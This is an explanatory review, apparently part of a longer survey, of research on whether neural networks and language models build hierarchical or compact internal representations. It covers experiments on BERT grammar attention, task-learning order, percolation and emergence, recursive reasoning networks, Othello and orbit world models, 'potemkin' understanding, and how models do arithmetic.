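The structure may depend on how long a model has trained as well as on its size. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that information about speech sounds, words and syntax appears in stages during training. Two models of different sizes could differ simply because one was further through those stages.

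A fair test would fit the same probes to a series such as Pythia, whose models share one training recipe across sizes, and compare copies saved at several points in training. It would also need separate controls for each size, because larger models usually have longer vectors, which give a probe more numbers to fit and bring random directions closer to perpendicular. Increasing the vector length from 2,048 to 8,192 numbers halves the typical cosine between two random directions to about 0.01, so a larger model could look tidier without being better organised.

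## Testing whether performance depends on hierarchical structure

A language model may contain grammar trees or concept hierarchies that it does not need. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) explains that such a structure may be a side effect of training that contributes nothing to performance, or a leftover that was useful only earlier in training. Deleting the structure from the finished model does not settle whether it is needed, because the rest of the model has adapted to it. Performance may collapse even if a model trained without the structure from the start would have done well.

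Researchers can test this better by intervening earlier. They can keep hierarchical structure from forming, delay it, or build it in, and then compare the result with a flatter system. Watching the order in which a model learns things is easier but gives weaker evidence.

### Keeping grammar out of the attention heads

Chen and colleagues trained BERT-style models, which fill in missing words. During ordinary training, some attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These links appeared abruptly, at a consistent point in each run, and the models' grammar improved soon afterwards. To find out whether the grammar depended on the links, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

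total loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ discourages the links and a negative λ encourages them. The table averages results from three random seeds after 300,000 training steps. The grammar test, BLiMP, pairs a correct sentence with a faulty one, such as "These patients do respect himself", and scores whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct one. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests run after fine-tuning.

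| Grammatical links | Loss | Grammar (BLiMP) | Understanding (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged throughout | 1.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.55 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.17 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on BLiMP, so discouraging the links removed about half of the gain from ordinary training. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because both grammar scores have a standard error of 0.05. GLUE scores hardly changed, although fine-tuning may have repaired some of the damage. Encouraging the links throughout training did little to improve grammar and made the models worse at everything else.

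Without the links, the models learned to predict missing words by relying more on distant words and less on nearby ones. This method began to lower their loss after about 6,000 steps, earlier than the links form in ordinary training. The two methods seem to compete. Models whose links were suppressed for only 3,000 steps had a slightly lower loss than ordinary ones at 100,000 steps (1.75 against 1.77), but the advantage was gone by 300,000. After much longer suppression, the links never formed in the usual burst, even after the penalty ended.

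For a BERT-style model trained this way, grammatical attention was necessary for part of its grammar but not for good scores on GLUE. But the penalty may have removed more than grammar. In "the dog chased the cat", "dog" is the subject of "chased" and also a good clue to its meaning, so a model that cannot attend to "dog" loses both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have suppressed something closely related to the links. Penalising attention to equally informative words that have no grammatical connection would help to separate the effect of losing grammar from that of losing clues to meaning. Each link also joins only two words, so a model could have all the links without representing phrases inside phrases.

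The experiment found a dependence that comparing ordinary runs would have missed. Across 25 ordinary BERT runs that differed only in their seed, those with more accurate grammatical links were no better at grammar, perhaps because every run had enough of them. When Chen and colleagues encouraged models to form these links, the models' grammar began to improve before the links had finished forming, which suggests that a moderate amount is enough.

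### The order in which models learn tasks

If models build complex skills out of simpler ones, they should learn the simpler ones first. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 checkpoints from each model's training. The study used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". It counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold, usually 80%.

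The models learned the tasks in a similar order. They learned to copy text first, then to change its case, then to change word forms, and then to translate. They learned most composite tasks and harder reasoning tasks last. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 means identical orders. This comparison includes a tenth model. The models came from four families and had different training data, so the agreement isn't due to one developer's choice of training text.

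The agreement depends on how one defines learning. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was only 0.09. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of a very low score early without being able to do the task. Under the fixed threshold, tasks that a model never learned tied for last place in its order, which may have raised the agreement.

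In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than any of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. If a composite and two parts appeared in random order without ties, the composite would come last only a third of the time, so composites do tend to come after their parts. The three clearest exceptions all involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used whole sentences and the composites used single words, so the "part" may have been the harder task.

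The tendency could arise even if models never built composites from their parts. Suppose a model gets "running" right 85% of the time and capitals right 85% of the time. If errors on the two are independent, it would get "RUNNING" right about 72% of the time, so both parts would pass the 80% threshold before the composite did. A model that learned each composite as a separate task would show the same order if composites were harder than their parts. Liu and colleagues stress that they designed the hierarchy themselves. "RUNNING" can be made in two steps, but they don't know whether a model makes it that way.

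They also predicted how accuracy on a composite would develop over training without using any scores on that composite. For each task, they averaged a model's internal values over prompts it had answered correctly, then predicted the composite's curve from the curves of tasks with similar averages. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. For OLMo 2 7B, the typical error was about 7 percentage points when the comparison tasks included the other composites, but 21 points when they included only simple tasks. So composites share something that their parts lack, perhaps the step of passing one result to the next operation. The method needs prompts that the model already answers correctly, so it can reconstruct how an ability developed but can't forecast one that the model still lacks.

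A stronger test would delay the model's learning of one of the parts. Researchers could remove most capitalised words from the training text. If the model then learned "RUNNING" later but "running" on time, this would suggest that the composite depends on capitalisation. However, removing capitalised words also removes examples of the composite itself, which could cause the same delay.

### Sudden gains after a model learns a general rule

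Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, did change the training data, using an artificial language whose rules they knew exactly. A grammar arranges subjects, verbs, adjectives and other parts of speech into sentences. Further rules determine which words go together, so a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language has 900 entities (people and things) and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. A small transformer learned to write sentences, unscramble them and write sentences containing given words. Every training step used fresh sentences, so more steps also meant more data.

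The model learned the rules in three stages. It wrote grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, its choice of verbs to connect subjects and objects suddenly went from almost always wrong to almost always right. At about 10,000 steps, it began to learn which descriptions suit which entities. Soon after the second and third stages began, it also got better at unscrambling and at using given words. Lubana and colleagues reserve "emergent" for cases like this, in which several tasks improve suddenly as a model learns a regularity in its data. The network stayed the same size throughout, so these jumps did not require more parameters.

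#### When scattered facts join up

Lubana and colleagues explain the third stage with percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters merge into a connected whole. If the model has read that men walk, that men jump and that lawyers walk, it can infer that lawyers may jump, because men and lawyers share a property. If a line joins every entity to each property it has appeared with, a chain of lines connects "lawyer" to "jump", even though the two have never appeared together. With few lines there are many small clusters, and the model can infer little. Past a certain number of lines, most of the clusters quickly join up.

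This threshold is easy to estimate. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties, and p the chance that any given entity and property have a line between them. An entity then has lines to about p × K properties, and each of those has lines to about p × E entities. Two steps therefore lead from one entity to about p² × E × K others. A cluster keeps growing if this number is greater than 1, so the threshold is

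p = 1 / √(E × K)

Each class in the experiment has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. The threshold is therefore about 400 of the 162,000 possible lines, so a model could in principle work out the class after seeing about 0.25% of them.

The theory predicts that the wait for the third stage grows with the square root of the number of properties, so quadrupling the properties should double the wait. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number, the time before the model's descriptions began to improve changed as predicted, and the learning of grammar was unaffected. The time before unscrambling began to improve changed much more, growing about eightfold when the properties quadrupled, and the paper does not explain why.

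Because the researchers changed the data and predicted the effect, this is better evidence than the order of learning alone. It supports the claim that sudden gains can follow the learning of a general rule. The rule doesn't have to involve hierarchy. Sentences in this language have phrases, but the ten classes are a flat grouping, and the percolation model would work equally well if the sentences had no phrases.

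### A network with a planner and a worker

Levels can also be part of a network's design. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a 27-million-parameter network with two parts, loosely inspired by the different speeds at which brain regions work. A fast, low-level part handles details, and a slow, high-level part is supposed to plan. In the standard set-up, the low-level part updates its internal state twice, then the high-level part updates its own once. Two of these cycles make a round, which ends with a draft answer. The network can run up to 16 rounds, each starting from the internal states at the end of the previous one. Each update uses four layers, so a puzzle can pass through 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers of computation, although the network has only eight different layers.

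*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which replaces both parts with a single two-layer network. The table compares the two models with an ordinary transformer that answers in one pass. All three learned from about 1,000 examples per type of puzzle, plus altered copies of most of them, without pretraining on text.

| | Ordinary transformer | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model |
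|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 27 million | 5 to 7 million |
| Very hard Sudoku | 0% | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Large mazes | 0% | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0% | 5.0% | 7.8% |

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model had up to 16 rounds to improve its answer and the ordinary transformer had one, so the apparent advantage of the planner and the worker in the first two columns could be due to the extra rounds. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a fairer comparison on the first set of coloured-grid puzzles. The testers replaced the two parts with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same, including the rounds. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of the original model. The two-part network also used more computation, which could account for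 some of the remaining gap.

#### Where the scores came from

The rounds of refinement mattered far more. According to ARC Prize, adding a second round during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from training with many rounds. A network trained that way scored over 15 points higher even when it was limited to a single round when answering.

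Training on altered copies of the puzzles, with the grids rotated or flipped or the colours swapped, also helped a great deal. So did training on the example grids from the test puzzles, which the benchmark permits because the answers stay hidden. When ARC Prize trained the network on only those examples, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% with the full training set. The network had mostly learned those particular puzzles, and training on other puzzles helped only modestly.

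Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments on Sudoku support the same conclusion. Giving the Tiny Recursive Model separate high-level and low-level networks doubled its parameters and lowered its score from 87.4% to 82.4%. Using four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions to keep the computation similar, lowered it to 79.5%. With so few training examples, the larger network probably memorised more and generalised less. The score fell by far the most, to 56.5%, when training adjusted the network only for the last steps of a round, as in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, instead of for a whole cycle.

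Jolicoeur-Martineau concludes that "hierarchy is not needed" and interprets the two internal states more simply, as a current answer and a scratchpad. The version with both states scored higher than one with a single state (71.9%) and one that split the scratchpad into six (77.6%). Although the Tiny Recursive Model drops the separate planner, it still updates its scratchpad six times for every update of its answer, so these results alone don't show that a network without any levels would do as well.

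Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, came closer to testing whether performance depends on hierarchical structure. They trained transformers that repeatedly update a single internal state, with no slow and fast parts, and compared them with the published Hierarchical Reasoning Model on Sudoku. One of these transformers solved slightly more puzzles than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Networks that could not repeatedly refine their answer did much worse, so performance on Sudoku depended on repeated refinement rather than hierarchy.

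#### Do the two parts plan and work?

After training, the two parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model differ. Wang and colleagues measured the number of independent directions in which each part's internal state varied while the network solved Sudoku. They found about 90 for the high-level part and 30 for the low-level part, compared with about 41 for both in an untrained network. Brain regions in mice show a similar difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the network needs the difference.

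Rodrigues and Kang intervened on the two states and found that their roles depended on the puzzle. In Sudoku, the high-level state held the developing solution. Freezing it early lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing the low-level state made almost no difference. In mazes, the low-level state held the route. When they replaced it with the low-level state from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step, when the network reads off its answer. If the high-level part were a general-purpose planner, it should have held the plan in both puzzles.

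In the same study, a simple probe could detect from either state, with about 88% accuracy, whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule. Yet removing the directions the probe used hurt performance no more than removing random ones. The network might not use this information, or it might store it in several places, so that losing one does little harm.

#### How much a puzzle network can show

These networks are extremely narrow. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a Hierarchical Reasoning Model trained on ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku solved 63.5% of new 9 × 9 puzzles but none of the much easier 4 × 4 ones. On the 4 × 4 grids, it filled 29% of the empty cells correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. On ARC-AGI, the network receives a code identifying each puzzle instead of worked examples, and ARC Prize found that it can therefore attempt only puzzles whose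 codes were in its training data. ARC Prize later noted that for tiny networks of this kind, all the substantial training on a task happens at test time.

A narrow, flat network solves hard Sudoku, so that task does not require built-in levels. This is much weaker evidence about what general intelligence requires. A separate planner might be useless in Sudoku, where the whole problem is visible and the rules never change, but valuable in a project that lasts for months and keeps changing. Similarly, if the Hierarchical Reasoning Model had beaten every flat network, that would not have shown that a system able to handle many kinds of problems needs the same design.

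### Which kinds of hierarchy these abilities need

Most of the evidence suggests that performance does not depend on a hierarchical architecture. The puzzles need many steps of computation, which a network can get by reusing the same layers. None of these studies compared flat and two-level networks at the size of a large language model, so levels might still make learning more efficient there without being necessary.

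The BERT experiment provides better evidence that performance depends on hierarchy in the representation. Preventing grammatical links during training reduced the models' grasp of grammar, and longer training did not make up for it. This evidence covers only one kind of structure, one design and one group of abilities. Nobody has yet shown in this way that a large model's reasoning depends on a hierarchy of concepts. Researchers could test this by penalising such a hierarchy during training, then comparing the model's performance on questions that require it and questions that don't.

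None of these experiments directly tests whether hierarchy in the data matters. Lubana and colleagues varied how many properties their language had but always kept its phrases. One could train identical networks on two artificial languages, one with phrases inside phrases and one without, with the languages matched for vocabulary, sentence length and how predictable each word is. If both networks made the same sudden gains on tasks that don't involve phrases, a general rule in the data would be enough to produce such gains, even without hierarchy.

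## Judging from behaviour whether a model's knowledge is organised

Most researchers cannot retrain a large model to see how it performs without some structure, so they have to test the finished model, adapt it to a new task or examine its internal values. A high score might come from a compact representation of the subject that the network reuses for every question, or from many partial rules that each cover some cases. Both can score equally well on familiar questions, so researchers have to change something, such as the questions or the task, to tell them apart.

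| What changes | With a compact model | With many partial rules |
|---|---|---|
| The question, within the same subject | A few new examples are enough | Success stays close to the new examples |
| The sample of cases | One law fits all the answers | A different formula fits each sample |
| The task, for example from defining a concept to using it | Success carries over | Success on one task is weak evidence about the others |
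| One internal component stops working | Many kinds of answer suffer | Mainly the matching cases suffer |

None of these signs is decisive. A network with enough rules can pass any finite test. It can also have a compact model of something other than what the researchers are looking for, and then fail their test as badly as if it had no compact model.

### The board inside an Othello model

In the board game Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, written only as lists of squares, without the board or the rules. On new games, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second copy was trained with all games starting from one of the four possible opening moves removed.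 Its first choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it had not simply memorised games.

The researchers then fitted probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal values. Probes that were small neural networks were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers could also control the model's predictions by editing the internal values so that the probe's output showed a different board. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time.

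Li and colleagues' linear probes failed because they classified each disc as black or white. The network predicts moves for both players, so a black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) used "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, and linear probes then recovered the board state almost perfectly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board layouts in seven language models trained on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

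The network's method for working out the board is less tidy. Researchers found that one neuron roughly follows this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules. Short decision trees of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board closely predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

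To test whether the rules mattered, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, compared with 8% of those where a different pattern made the same move legal. But many neurons fitted no short rule, and the researchers cite other work that found circuits for flipping discs across the whole board.

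These findings are compatible. The network uses a single representation of the board to choose moves, and many local rules help to fill in and read that representation. An ability can therefore depend on a compact set of variables even if many local rules compute them.

#### Does the model learn new things in terms of the board?

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Othello models rely on the board when they learn something new. Each model was fine-tuned on 100 tiny datasets in which every board position had a random label, 0 or 1. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to move sequences that lead to the same board, and should not systematically give the same label to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second. The same network without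 pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84.

The pretrained models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. This grouping makes sense for a model trained only to predict the next move, but it loses information about the rest of the board.

Other results from the same paper are more favourable to pretraining. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time with pretraining and 75.4% without. The transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board during pretraining that the tests with random labels did not reveal.

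### Planets without gravitation

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment concerns planets. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton explained them with a force that also applies to falling apples and tides:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position for systems outside its training data.

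They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model predicted the rest badly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar cases it has seen. The formula search recovered Newton's law from that method's answers all five times.

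A smaller test covered three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given 450 positions of a planet and the force values for ten of them, without being told that the values were forces, and had to supply the values for the rest. Most results were poor. Newton's law was in the training text of all three models, so the difficulty was probably in recognising that it applied.

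#### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its internal values. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's own computation accounted for much of the first probe's accuracy.

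Internò and colleagues blame narrow fine-tuning data. All the stars in it had the same mass, and fine-tuning weakened the network's information about speed and distance. That could explain the poor force predictions for our solar system, which has only one star. It explains the five strange formulas less convincingly, because the stars in that experiment varied up to tenfold in mass. The probe's success also doesn't show that the network used the force to predict the orbits.

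Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova. A linear probe recovered little information about the supernova's energy, with a correlation of about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, because the networks learned to predict the energy during the test itself.

#### Kepler or Newton

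Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the original training. Vafa's model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, with random starting values. At first, neighbouring positions were therefore no more alike to the network than distant ones, and even the trained model had only a rough map of space. In a simpler experiment with oscillating points, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error was proportional to

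V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

They then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding noise in training to make the models more robust. Models with a context of 100 positions predicted orbits well, and linear probes recovered the dimensions of each ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect. The probes recovered the force less accurately, at about 0.9. In models with a context of only two positions, probes recovered the force at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9.

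The reason is that two positions are enough if the model can work out the acceleration:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

A model given a long history can instead fit the whole ellipse, which is less sensitive to noise. The models with longer histories did predict more accurately, so training for accuracy alone did not favour Newton's method.

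An ellipse is also a compact, organised description, although it applies only to orbits. A model that fails to recover Newton's law may therefore have learned a good description of something narrower, so the failure alone doesn't show that it relies on a jumble of rules.

### Defining a concept and using it

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly usually assumes that the student can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this works for people in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so correct answers to a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the likely misunderstandings. If a model can go wrong in other ways, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that it understands. The researchers call a correct answer without the matching understanding a "potemkin",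 after the fake villages of the Russian legend.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to decide whether something was an example of a concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example. In a separate test, models produced an example and later judged whether it was correct. The table shows how often three of the models failed. The paper doubles some of these rates so that 1 means random guessing, but the table gives them as undoubled percentages.

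| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when producing | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself but made more editing mistakes than the other two models. Contradictory knowledge and consistent misunderstanding seem to be different problems, and a single potemkin rate combines them.

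The main weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how people do on the same tasks. They give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet and would still make a mistake in writing one. Their simulation partly answers the worry that a definition is too easy a test, because requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition improved later performance only modestly.

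A second, automatic test is harder to interpret. A model answers an exam question, then writes related questions and answers them, getting some wrong on purpose. It then grades those answers. Mancoridis and colleagues count how often the grade disagrees with whether the answer was meant to be correct, and call the result a lower bound on potemkins. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. This is inconsistent, but a slip in counting generations would look the same as not understanding what a cousin is. Asking the same question many times would help to tell them apart, because only a misunderstanding should recur.

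All the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates should not be applied to the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Two accounts of how models add

Researchers can compare a model's arithmetic answers with the calculation that produces them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters. It used patching to find the neurons that mattered most, about 200 in each of the middle and later layers, and found that most responded to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron favours every answer between 150 and 180, while others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Each neuron makes the right answer slightly more probable, and together they usually pick out 158. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics".

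Disabling the neurons for one pattern in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reduced accuracy on problems with that pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Accuracy stayed above zero because other rules still favoured the right answer. Problems that the model got wrong matched slightly more rules than the ones it got right, but those rules favoured the correct answer less strongly. In a Pythia model, the rules accumulated gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

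Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something much more like an algorithm. They studied two of the same models, Pythia and GPT-J, as well as Llama 3.1 8B, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on several dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 units. To add two numbers, a model adds their angles. For 36 + 59, two of the dials work like this:

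| Dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn every 10 units | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | 5 |
| One turn every 100 units | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the slow dial, so a small error could turn 95 into 94. On the fast dial they are 36° apart, which makes an error in the last digit much less likely. The slow dial then only needs to be accurate to within a few units.

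To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's internal values for a number with values calculated from the line and four dials. This restored the right answer nearly as well as the model's own values did. The replacement worked less well for some tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the line and dials do not fully describe how the model represents numbers.

The two descriptions overlap more than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers could implement one of Nikankin's rules and also read Kantamneni and Tegmark's two-unit dial. The models could represent numbers in an orderly way and still rely on many imperfect neurons to turn them into an answer. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic patterns as only part of the mechanism. Neither account describes a perfect method, since GPT-J got 80.5% of these simple sums right and Llama 3.1 got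 98.0%.

#### Following the steps in a larger model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. A model's correct description of a method is therefore poor evidence that it uses that method.

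The same work found a real intermediate step in how the model answered a geography question. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model was combining two facts, but it also had a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, so one answer can draw on both a reusable step and a shortcut.

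Rules of thumb also don't fully explain how one chess network chooses its moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves internally, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

### Knowledge in fragments

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) suggests that good performance can hide badly organised knowledge. Its "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to split what should be one idea into disconnected pieces and to tangle behaviours that should be independent. The main experiment compares networks that draw the same picture. Networks that emerged from an open-ended evolutionary search had fairly clean, separate parts, while conventionally trained ones did not.

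A network that draws one picture is very different from a language model, and the hypothesis remains a conjecture for language models. The Othello neurons look fractured because different neurons handle the same pattern in different places, but the network has to check every square in a single pass, so some repetition may be unavoidable. A better test would be to correct a language model's mistake in one setting and see whether closely related mistakes disappear and unrelated abilities stay intact. The correction should not spread to the related mistakes if the model's knowledge is fractured, and it should damage unrelated abilities if the knowledge is entangled.

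### Larger models and the effect of scale

The clearest evidence of patchy knowledge comes from small or fairly old models. The orbit network had 109 million parameters and was trained only on coordinates, so it could not have connected the motion of planets with that of falling objects. A frontier model has been trained on physics textbooks, and it can write a program to fit a formula and then test the formula. The knowledge behind its first guess may be no better organised, but the whole system has more ways to correct that guess.

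People also rely on partial rules. Many can add fractions but cannot explain why the method works. If patchy knowledge ruled out understanding, it would rule out much human understanding too. A fair comparison would measure how far people and models can each apply a new idea to unfamiliar cases.

If the models behind the 2026 Navier–Stokes proof have disorganised knowledge, that did not stop them from finding a proof that passed a computer check. Such a check can make up for unreliable rules by rejecting their mistakes. Disorganised knowledge could still make a system less reliable in work that nobody can check, or less efficient, which is what matters on Krakauer and colleagues' view of intelligence.

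There is little sign so far that knowledge becomes better organised simply because a model is larger. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the Othello board from a single-layer network, although Singh and colleagues cite evidence that the network's representation of the board gets stronger with depth. In the oscillating-points experiment, giving each token more than about eight numbers hardly improved the map of space, while using fewer bins improved it greatly. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of rules in Llama 3 at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 adds more accurately than GPT-J but appears to use the same dials. The basic arrangement, like the geometry of word categories, doesn't seem to need a large model.

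Most of these comparisons use models from different developers or only two model sizes. A better test would use a series such as Pythia and compare models of different sizes that score equally on familiar questions. If the larger models needed fewer examples to learn a related task, or gave more consistent answers when the task changed from defining a concept to using it, size would have improved something beyond what the score measures.
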